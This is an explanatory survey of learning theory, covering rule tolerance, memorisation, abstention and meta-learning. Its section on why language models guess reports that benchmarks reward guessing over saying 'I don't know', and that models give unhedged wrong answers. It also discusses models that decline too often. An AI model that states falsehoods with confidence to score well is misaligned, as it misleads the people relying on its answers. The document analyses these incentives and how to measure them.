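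Recall measures different things in different tasks. When the learner must predict a label, recall is high if the short-term store already predicts that label correctly. In one simulation, 20 inputs with fixed labels appeared among random inputs with random labels, and the gate improved learning in the long-term store. So a correct prediction is a rough substitute for the estimate of predictability that Sun and colleagues' theory requires.

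The best direct evidence comes from fruit flies, which form a long-term memory of a smell paired with an outcome only after repeated pairings. A neuron involved in short-term memory normally suppresses a dopamine neuron that controls long-term learning. Short-term learning about something unpleasant weakens the first neuron, which releases the dopamine neuron from suppression and allows long-term learning to begin. In songbirds, a learned song moves into the long-term pathway faster when the bird performs better. This agrees with the model but doesn't reveal the mechanism.

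In their reply to reviewers, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar acknowledge that their model doesn't address generalisation and cannot consolidate anything after a single experience, although one frightening event can leave a lasting memory. The model's gate selects memories that recur, which may not be the ones that predict well. A rumour that someone repeats in the same words would easily pass the gate, but under Sun and colleagues' theory it would consolidate less than a rare remark from a reliable source.

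### How many exceptions can a rule have?

Children learning a language face the same choice about each possible rule. They can extend it to new words and memorise the exceptions, or memorise every word separately. The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, gives an exact threshold. A rule that could apply to *N* words is *productive*, meaning that the learner extends it to new words, if and only if its number of exceptions *e* satisfies

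$$e\le\frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

The limit is four exceptions for a vocabulary of ten words, 21 for 100 words and 587 for 5,000. As a share of the vocabulary, it falls from 40 per cent to under 12 per cent, so a rule is easier to learn from a small vocabulary. In a collection of speech to children, 127 of 1,022 English verbs had irregular past tenses. This is below the limit of 147, so the "-ed" rule passes.

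Yang derives the threshold from the time it takes to find a word. Suppose that a speaker searches a list of *N* words in order of frequency, so that the *i*-th word takes *i* steps. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The *i*-th word therefore accounts for a share $1/(iH_N)$ of all uses, where $H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$. Without a rule, the average search takes

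$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\cdot\frac{1}{iH_N}=\frac{N}{H_N}$$

steps. With a rule, the speaker first checks the list of exceptions. An exception takes $e/H_e$ steps on average, by the same reasoning. Any other word takes *e* steps, because the speaker has to go through all the exceptions before applying the rule. The average is now

$$\frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e}+\left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e.$$

The rule is worth having as long as this is no more than $N/H_N$. Replacing each sum *H* with a logarithm puts the break-even point at about $N/\ln N$ exceptions. For 100 words, the approximation allows 21 exceptions and the exact sums allow 23, so the approximation is fairly good.

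A more important assumption is that exceptions are no more common than other words, so the formula assigns them a share *e*/*N* of all uses. But many English irregulars, such as "go", "have" and "do", are among the most common verbs. If the exceptions were exactly the *e* most frequent words, a rule would be faster however many there were, because a regular word would take *e* steps, which is fewer than its rank in the full list. The derivation therefore explains why a limit might exist, but data are needed to support the formula itself.

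Some of that support comes from infants. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, most of which followed a rule for changing the word order. The limit for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions. The infants extended the rule when there were five exceptions but not six. They did no better with no exceptions than with five, which suggests an all-or-nothing decision.

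A fixed rule of "at least two-thirds regular" would predict the same result, since 11 of 16 is above two-thirds and ten is below. Distinguishing this rule from Yang's formula requires a different number of items. Kathryn Schuler and colleagues taught nine invented nouns to children aged five to seven. Yang's formula sets a limit of 4.1 exceptions for nine items, and the children extended the regular form when four nouns were exceptions but not when six were. With four exceptions, only 56 per cent of the nouns were regular, a smaller share than the ten of 16 from which the infants failed to generalise. This favours Yang's formula, although the children and infants differed in age and task.

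The principle also offers an explanation for errors that children later stop making. English speakers can say "assign them a task" but not "donate them a book", and young children say things like "I delivered you pizzas". Yang ranked verbs of this kind by frequency. Of the 40 most common, ten do not occur in the construction, just under the limit of 10.8 exceptions. Of the 50 most common, 16 do not, over the limit of 12.8. A child with a small vocabulary should therefore extend the pattern too far, then use it only with memorised verbs as the vocabulary grows.

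A rule that fails may still work for a smaller group of words. None of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns to be productive for the whole language. According to *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), the learner then divides the nouns by gender and sound and applies the test again within each group. This is a plausible way to learn, but it makes the principle harder to refute, because a researcher can look for a grouping that passes the test. Yang accepts that one must know what form the rules take before counting exceptions.

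The Tolerance Principle counts different words and ignores how often each occurs. Hans-Olav Enger objected in 2022 that other factors also determine productivity. Yang (2023), in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, replies that he and others who use the principle never claimed otherwise, and that it describes how frequency interacts with the rest of the grammar. Experiments on adults are less favourable to the principle. In one, adults matched the frequencies they heard instead of adopting a rule outright, and in another, both the number of different words and how often they were repeated mattered.

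Friedman and colleagues tested whether the threshold also holds for a neural network. They trained many copies of a small language model, BabyBERTa, on invented sentences in which three words appeared and then reappeared in a new order, with one order for regular sentences and another for exceptions. Accuracy did not drop significantly at the threshold in any of six tests. Contrary to the principle, repetition helped. With ten passes through the data the model learned something from 2,000 sentences, but with four passes it learned nothing even from 4,000.

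The test measured whether the model preferred the regular order to an order that never appeared in training. A model could pass it without having learned the regular order as the general rule, so high accuracy above the threshold isn't strong evidence against the principle. The lack of a sudden change is stronger evidence against applying the principle to every kind of learner, but it doesn't necessarily count against applying it to children, since a neural network doesn't search a list word by word.

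### One network for rules and facts

A language model has to hold regular verbs, irregular verbs and the names of capitals in the same set of weights. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this with a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label follows a rule,

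$$y=\operatorname{sign}(w_\star\cdot x),$$

where $w_\star$ is a hidden list of weights. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is a "fact", decided by tossing a coin. The learner doesn't know which labels are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also return the right label for every fact in its training data.

During training, a learner cannot tell facts from errors. Half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, so data with 10 per cent facts look exactly like data with 5 per cent wrong labels. Whether the learner should fit those labels depends on what people want from it. For example, it should ignore a spelling mistake but store an irregular verb, even if each appears only once.

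*Regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, controls how closely the learner fits its training labels. A learner that can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs cannot do well on both tasks at any level of regularisation. Even if it found $w_\star$ exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong.

Kernel predictors can do better because they have room for both. The *kernel* is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. In the mathematical limit of very large inputs, Farné and colleagues show that all the kernels they consider behave like

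$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is near 0 for two unrelated inputs and 1 for an input compared with itself. The first term captures the rule. The second is negligible for a new input, because squaring a number near 0 makes it much smaller, but it has its full value when a training input comes up again. It therefore lets the learner store a label for one input with little effect on the others.

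The ratio of $\mu_1$ to $\mu_\star$ divides the learner's capacity between the rule and the facts. If training minimises the squared error, the best regularisation for learning the rule is

$$c\,\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2,\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1,$$

or zero if this is negative. The term $\mu_\star^2$ is subtracted because the storing part of the kernel does some of the work of regularisation. It absorbs the random labels, which would otherwise distort the rule. If $\mu_\star^2$ is too small, the learner needs a penalty to make up the difference, and the penalty makes it forget facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is too large, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. When the two terms are equal, it needs no penalty, recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. With 10 per cent facts, this happens when $\mu_\star^2$ is about 0.94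 times $\mu_1^2$. With 50 per cent, it has to be about 5.3 times as large.

A learner can memorise facts while adding little error on new cases. When 10 per cent of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest error on new cases that any method could reach is 20.1 per cent. The balanced kernel reaches 20.8 per cent while recalling every fact. The gap matters more with larger datasets, because a hundred times as much data would cut the best possible error about a hundredfold but the kernel's only about tenfold. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

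They also tried the problem on photographs, using cats and dogs whose labels followed the rule and 1,228 cars with random labels. They trained each network, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. In a network whose earlier layers had random weights, the amount that worked best for new cats and dogs produced the wrong labels for many of the cars. A trained two-layer network did better on both tasks, and a trained four-layer network labelled every car correctly at the amount that worked best for new cats and dogs.

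This suggests that learned features can largely remove the conflict, although Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth alone is responsible. Their choice of facts probably helped, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs and a network can easily keep the two groups apart, whereas nothing about the form of "go" marks it as irregular. A network also doesn't have to keep the same division throughout training, since transformers can shift between memorising and generalising as they learn.

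### Rare cases

In the Rules-and-Facts model, memorising is useful because the learner has to recall its training data. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorising can also be necessary for accuracy on new cases when the data has a *long tail*, in which many rare kinds of case together make up a large share of the total.

Suppose half of the mushrooms in a vast forest belong to rare kinds that follow no known rule, and a forager learns the labels of 1,000 mushrooms picked at random. If each rare kind makes up one mushroom in 1,000, there are 500 such kinds, and the forager will see about 184 of them exactly once. These kinds make up 18.4 per cent of the mushrooms the forager will meet later. A forager who forgot the labels of these kinds and guessed would mislabel an extra 9 per cent of all mushrooms.

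In another forest, each rare kind makes up only one mushroom in a million. The forager will see about 500 of these kinds once each, but together they account for 0.05 per cent of future mushrooms, so remembering them barely helps. The forager can't tell from a single sighting whether a kind is moderately or extremely rare. Storing the label is the safer choice, because it helps a lot in the first forest and does almost no harm in the second.

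Feldman's theorem generalises this. Failing to fit an example whose kind appeared only once in the sample raises a learner's error, on average, by the expected frequency of that kind, given that the kind appeared once. When the distribution of kinds has a long tail, this frequency is around one divided by the number of examples, and the errors add up. Methods that limit memorisation, such as those that protect the privacy of people in the training data, therefore tend to lose accuracy, particularly on rare kinds.

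The argument holds only if the data has such a tail, the learner has no rule that covers the rare kinds, and the learner has to answer. A learner that may decline could leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone. Wrong labels weaken the argument less than one might expect. If half of the once-seen labels were set by coin toss, a stored label would still be right three times out of four, while a guess would be right half the time. A wrong label stored for one kind of mushroom also causes mistakes only on that kind, whereas noise in a general rule can cause mistakes on every new case.

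## When should a learner decline to answer?

*Abstention* means declining to answer when the evidence does not settle the case. For example, a forager who leaves an unfamiliar mushroom alone runs no risk of being poisoned by it but may miss a good meal. Whether abstaining is the better choice depends on how likely the best available answer is to be wrong, and on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer.

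### The price of an answer

Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer 1, and abstaining *d*. If the learner's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, while abstaining costs *d* whatever the truth is. The learner should therefore answer only if

$$1-p\le d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge 1-d.$$

This is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If *d* = 0.2, the learner should answer only when it is at least 80 per cent confident. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so the learner should never abstain if *d* is above 0.5.

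When some mistakes are worse than others, a learner needs a different level of confidence for each answer. Suppose the forager can take doubtful mushrooms to an expert, and that the loss is 1 for eating a poisonous mushroom, 0.05 for throwing away a safe one, and 0.01 for visiting the expert. Eating a mushroom is then better than asking only if the forager is more than 99 per cent sure it is safe, while throwing it away is better than asking only if the forager is more than 80 per cent sure it is poisonous. Without an expert, the forager has no way to decline to answer, because leaving a mushroom alone has the same effect as calling it poisonous.

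*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. The demand for exact probabilities is a little too strict because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the learner only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. With *d* = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

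Two numbers describe a learner that may abstain. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. In the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), let $g(x)$ be 1 if the learner answers case *x* and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

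In the earlier example of the wood with 100 mushrooms, smell is the true sign of poison and 20 mushrooms are of unfamiliar kinds. A forager who follows the colour rule judges every mushroom and gets those 20 wrong, for a total loss of 20. A forager who abstains on the unfamiliar kinds has a coverage of 80 per cent, a selective risk of zero and, if *d* = 0.2, a total loss of only 4. Abstaining on all 100 mushrooms also avoids errors, but the total loss is 20, the same as with the colour rule.

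### Answering only where the rules agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a learner that needs no probabilities. It answers a new case only if every hypothesis in its version space (the hypotheses consistent with its examples) gives the same answer. If the learner can represent the true rule and the labels contain no errors, the true rule is in the version space, so a unanimous answer is always right.

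No other learner with this guarantee can answer more cases. If a learner answers a case on which two consistent hypotheses disagree, either hypothesis could be the true rule, and the answer is wrong under one of them.

After seeing the four familiar kinds of mushroom, a learner limited to single-feature rules has only the colour rule and the smell rule left. These disagree on every unseen kind, so it abstains on all four. One example of a red, mild mushroom is enough for it to classify the rest, because a safe one rules out the colour rule and a poisonous one rules out the smell rule. A learner that can represent all 256 labellings abstains on every kind it hasn't seen, because the labellings that fit its examples always split evenly between safe and poisonous. A learner that can abstain therefore still needs an inductive bias to classify kinds it hasn't seen.

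For a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of hypotheses, a set $X$ of possible inputs and *m* random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{coverage}\ge 1-\frac{1}{m}\Bigl((\ln 2)\min\{|\mathcal{F}|,|X|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Bigr).$$

With the six single-feature rules (each sign and its opposite), 100 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the learner will classify at least 93 per cent of new mushrooms from the same wood and decline the rest. In a different wood it may classify a much smaller share, but its answers will still be right as long as the same rule holds there.

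Coverage can be much lower when the set of hypotheses is infinite. Suppose the learner separates two classes with a straight line, and the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many examples the learner has, for any new point there is a line that fits them all but separates that point from its neighbours on the arc, so coverage is zero. This is a worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage grows with the number of examples when the cases are drawn from a mixture of bell curves. The learner can decide whether to answer without listing the infinitely many lines, by adding the new case to its examples with each label in turn. It abstains if a line can separate the classes both times.

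### Asking for the answer

In the mushroom example, abstaining is most valuable if somebody then supplies the label. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) built a framework around this in *Knows What It Knows*. Cases arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each case, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the right answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a set limit, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

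With a finite set *H* of hypotheses and no noise, the learner can use the unanimity rule. It says "I don't know" only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, so learning the right answer eliminates at least one of them. The learner can therefore say "I don't know" at most $|H|-1$ times, which means at most once for the two surviving mushroom rules.

Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a fight will break out from the group present. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups to memorise, but only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

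The framework suits learners whose choices determine what they see. In another example, a traveller repeatedly picks one of three routes and learns the costs of only the stretches it uses. After the first trip, a learner that fits a plausible formula to what it has seen estimates 13 for the route it took and 14 for each of the others. It therefore takes the same route for ever, although one of the others costs 12. A learner that marks the untried stretch as unknown has a reason to try it.

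A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. For rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present", with 40 features to choose from, a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never make a mistake may need on the order of a million "I don't know"s. *Knows what it knows* is an extreme version of Chow's rule, because *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes it as the case in which a mistake is penalised infinitely more than an abstention. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses a setting in between, where a learner is allowed a few mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions.

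### Unanimous and wrong

The guarantee fails if the learner can't represent the true rule. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if it is at least two of red, bitter and large. The four familiar kinds also fit this rule. The single-feature learner now sees a large, red, mild mushroom, which is poisonous. This eliminates the smell rule, so the learner answers by colour for all other mushrooms. It wrongly calls small, red, mild mushrooms poisonous and large, brown, bitter ones safe.

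In the framework of Li, Littman and Walsh, this learner would never find out that it is wrong, because it sees right answers only after saying "I don't know", and it stops saying that once it has one hypothesis left. A single wrong label can have the same effect by eliminating the true rule. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that even when no hypothesis is perfect, a learner that abstains in some region can give the same answers as its best hypothesis everywhere else, including that hypothesis's mistakes.

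Most learners have too many hypotheses to compare, so they rely on a confidence score. A score is *calibrated* if, for instance, answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But a score that is calibrated on one source of cases may not be calibrated on another. In the wood where the mushroom learner trained, the colour rule was always right, so a learner that uses it can be fully confident and still be calibrated there. In the new wood, this learner cannot tell a red, mild mushroom from any other red one, so it gives both the same score. No threshold can separate its 20 wrong answers from its 80 right ones. The unanimity rule would have abstained on exactly those 20 cases.

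One rough method is to train several copies of a network and abstain where they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that their image networks disagreed more often on objects in unusual settings, so disagreement gives some warning. But copies with the same architecture and training data can all learn the same shortcut.

### Why language models guess

The language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such *hallucinations*, meaning plausible falsehoods, to two stages of a model's development.

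The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated model will hallucinate about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The share seen once matters because it is an estimate of how much the learner has not seen at all. In the earlier forest with 500 rare kinds, the share seen once and the share never seen are both about 18 per cent.

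Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 and a threshold of zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

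They propose stating a penalty *L* for wrong answers in each question. Answering then has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence. The threshold rises to 75 per cent if a wrong answer loses 3 points, and to 90 per cent if it loses 9.

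Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring models by accuracy rewards guessing over abstaining. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a test of short facts and got over three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the errors of all four models, but also their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

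Such tests provably reward guessing, but the proof doesn't establish how much of models' guessing they cause. They are a plausible cause, because developers use test scores to select models and training methods. Training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to when it should abstain. For example, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

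### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing information or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain on mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition, even though the models can detect the flaw.

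Some newer models guess much less. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test of factual knowledge that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put it at 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. This version of the test dropped some questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. But the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose by 14 percentage points to 50 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

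Models also differ widely in how often they decline on the same task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. Overall, they declined 66 per cent of the time and classified the species 33.6 per cent of the time, but the classification rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model.

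A model that doesn't abstain could still warn the user by hedging, but in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Although hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 against 40.2 per cent), a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so the models had to guess. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to these questions stated the assumption or mentioned the gap first.

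### Abstaining too much

A learner that abstains too often is useless, and a low error rate can hide this. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only what it could get from a database or a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate (1 per cent) in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, but it was not among the leaders on overall score.

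The remedy is to penalise abstentions as well as errors. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis test, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score. The shares of right and wrong answers below follow from their published figures, and readers can use them to calculate each model's score under other penalties.

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
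|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fable is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 3, Fable barely beats a model that never answers. The last column assumes that each model would answer the same questions under the heavier penalty, though a well-designed model should answer fewer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to make this adjustment by stating the reward for abstaining in each prompt. The evaluation varies that reward from 0.2 to 0.8 over 8,220 prompts. Only 44.7 per cent of them are unanswerable, so a model can't do well by always declining.

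The harm from abstaining depends on what happens next. It is small if a doctor can look at the scan, or if one more example settles many later cases, and large if nobody else can answer in time. The harm may also fall unevenly. A learner that answers 90 per cent of cases may decline a tenth of the cases of every kind, or it may answer all the common kinds and never answer a rare one.

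## Can a learner acquire its inductive bias from earlier tasks?

Suppose the forager who couldn't choose between the colour rule and the smell rule has already picked mushrooms in 20 other woods. Smell was the sign of poison in 19 of them, and colour in one. The four familiar kinds of mushroom in the new wood still fit both rules equally well, but experience in the other woods now gives the forager a reason to favour the smell rule.

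*Meta-learning* means learning an inductive bias from many earlier tasks. An inner learner solves each task from that task's examples. An outer process measures the inner learner's performance across tasks and adjusts what that learner starts with, such as its features, its initial weights or the set of rules it considers.

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, give a simple example. The inner learner chooses its weights *w* by minimising

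$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(w,z_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-u\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the average loss on the task's *m* examples, and the second pulls the weights towards a starting guess *u*. The outer process chooses *u* from many tasks, and the inner learner keeps it fixed. The forager who turned a harvest of 50 more than average into an estimate of ten more was acting as an inner learner with a starting guess of zero. If spots under oaks in earlier woods usually yielded 20 more than average, the forager can pull the estimate just as hard towards 20 instead, and the estimate for an oak spot with the same harvest becomes (50 + 4 × 20)/5 = 26.

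### How many tasks, and how many examples of each?

The standard theory of this set-up comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000). Baxter points out that with only one task, learning a bias is the same as ordinary learning, because the best bias would leave only the right hypothesis, and finding that hypothesis is the original problem.

Baxter therefore assumes an *environment*, a probability distribution *Q* over tasks. The outer learner receives a family of hypothesis spaces, each of which is a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses that an inner learner could use. It sees *m* examples of each of *n* tasks and picks one hypothesis space for all of them. The aim is to make

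$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Bigl[\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\text{er}_P(h)\Bigr]$$

small, where $\text{er}_P(h)$ is the error of hypothesis *h* on task *P*. A good hypothesis space contains a good hypothesis for almost any task the environment produces, though a different one for each task.

A count shows why related tasks help each other. Suppose mushrooms have 20 yes/no features, and poison depends on the same three of them in every wood, but the rule that connects the three differs between woods. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features and 256 rules for each choice. To write down the rules for *n* woods, one names the three features once (about 10.2 bits) and then gives one rule per wood (8 bits each). The cost per wood is

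$$8+\frac{10.2}{n}\ \text{bits},$$

which is 18.2 bits for a single wood and about 9 bits each for ten. A learner needs more examples when it has more hypotheses to choose from, so sharing the cost of finding the features reduces the number of examples it needs in each wood.

Baxter proves a result of the same form for neural networks in which all tasks share *k* features, computed by *W* weights, and each task combines the features in its own way. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples that guarantees good generalisation on each task grows like

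$$k+\frac{W}{n}.$$

With ten features and 10,000 shared weights, the number of examples needed per task falls from 10,010 for one task to 110 for 100 tasks, up to a constant factor. Once the learner has the features, a new task needs a number of examples proportional to *k* alone. Extra tasks don't help if they share no weights (*W* = 0), but if they share nearly all of them, the number of examples needed per task is almost inversely proportional to the number of tasks.

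The number of tasks needed for the theorem's guarantee also grows in proportion to *W*, so 10,000 shared weights would need well over 10,000 tasks. Real problems can need far fewer. Baxter reports an experiment in which a measure of distance learned from 400 Japanese characters was used unchanged to learn 2,600 others. Here earlier tasks provided the measure of distance that the nearest-neighbour method needs.

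All of this assumes that future tasks come from the same environment as the earlier ones, and there is no guarantee for a task from a different environment. Even within the same environment, the guarantee covers only the average error across tasks. If the best hypothesis in the chosen space for each task has an error of 2 per cent on average, that error could still be 20 per cent or more on up to a tenth of new tasks.

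Nor can more examples of the same tasks make up for a lack of variety. Jose and Simeone separate the uncertainty within each task from the uncertainty about the environment. They consider outer learners that train and test the inner learner on separate examples of each task. For these, the expected gap between the loss on new tasks and on the *N* earlier ones is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I}{N}},$$

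where *I* measures how much the chosen bias depends on the particular data, and $\sigma^2$ how widely the loss can vary. The bound shrinks with the number of tasks, so a million mushrooms from one wood can't replace visits to other woods.

### Bags of marbles

Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", also described a case in which experience with earlier tasks makes a single example informative. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. A single black marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the other marbles in that bag are black. The inference relies on an *overhypothesis*, that each bag contains marbles of one colour.

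Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, use the word for any abstract knowledge that determines which hypotheses a learner considers one level down. They show how a learner could acquire such knowledge by the ordinary rules of probability. In their model, $\beta$ is the average share of black marbles across all bags, and $\alpha$ describes how mixed the bags are. If $\alpha$ is small, each bag is nearly all one colour. If it is large, every bag resembles the average. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is black too is

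$$\frac{\alpha\beta+1}{\alpha+1}.$$

With $\beta$ at one half, this is 99.5 per cent when $\alpha=0.01$ and only 55 per cent when $\alpha=10$.

The same formula lets the learner estimate $\alpha$ from earlier bags. Suppose it draws two marbles from each of 20 bags and every pair matches. This result is about 170,000 times as likely with $\alpha = 0.01$ as with $\alpha = 10$, so the learner can be confident that bags are uniform after seeing only two marbles from each.

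After Kemp and colleagues gave their model ten all-black and ten all-white bags of marbles, a single black marble from a new bag was enough for it to estimate that 99 per cent of that bag was black. A version that couldn't learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$ estimated 75 per cent, whatever the earlier bags had contained.

What a learner has learned can also apply to colours it has never seen. If a new bag yields a green marble, a learner that expects each bag to hold a single colour will predict that the rest are green. A learner that has only concluded "every bag is all black or all white", which also fits the earlier bags, has no basis for predicting the rest.

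The model predicts that, with a fixed total of 64 marbles, the best way to teach that bags are uniform is to show two marbles from each of 32 bags. If the learner sees one marble from each of 64 bags, it learns nothing about uniformity, because it never sees whether two marbles from the same bag match. If it sees 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learns a lot about those two but little about bags in general.

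Children seem to learn an overhypothesis of this kind about words. By the age of two, they expect objects with the same name to share a shape, even if the colour and texture differ. In an experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning four invented names, such as "zup". Each name applied to two objects with the same shape but different sizes, textures and colours. The researchers then showed the children an object from a new category and asked which of three others belonged with it. The children picked the one with the matching shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a second experiment. Random choice would give 33 per cent in both. Children of that age don't normally do this without training.

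Kemp and colleagues' model reproduces the preference from the same eight objects but fails to predict one of Smith's results. Children who saw the same pairs of objects without names did not extend the lesson to new categories, whereas the model would learn just as well without names as long as its input specified which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised the paired objects formed a category. Alternatively, children may learn about names specifically, which the model cannot represent.

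### Learning what counts as similar

The forager who described mushrooms by whether colour and smell "match" sorted them differently from one who used colour and smell directly. A learner may be able to work out which description to use from concepts it has already learned.

Austerweil and Griffiths (2010), in *Learning hypothesis spaces and dimensions through concept learning*, treat this as a choice among hypothesis spaces, where each hypothesis is a set of objects that might share a name. A hypothesis *h* containing |*h*| objects gives each a probability of 1/|*h*| of appearing as an example. Three examples that fit both a set of five objects and a set of 25 therefore favour the smaller set by 5³ = 125 to one. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, call this preference the size principle and note that it assumes someone chose the examples from inside the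 concept, as a parent or teacher would.

To judge a whole hypothesis space $H_m$, the learner asks how well it accounts for every concept *C* seen so far:

$$P(H_m\mid\text{concepts})\propto P(H_m)\prod_{C}\;\sum_{h\in H_m}P(h\mid H_m)\prod_{x\in C}P(x\mid h).$$

It then generalises with each space separately and averages the answers, giving more weight to spaces with a higher probability.

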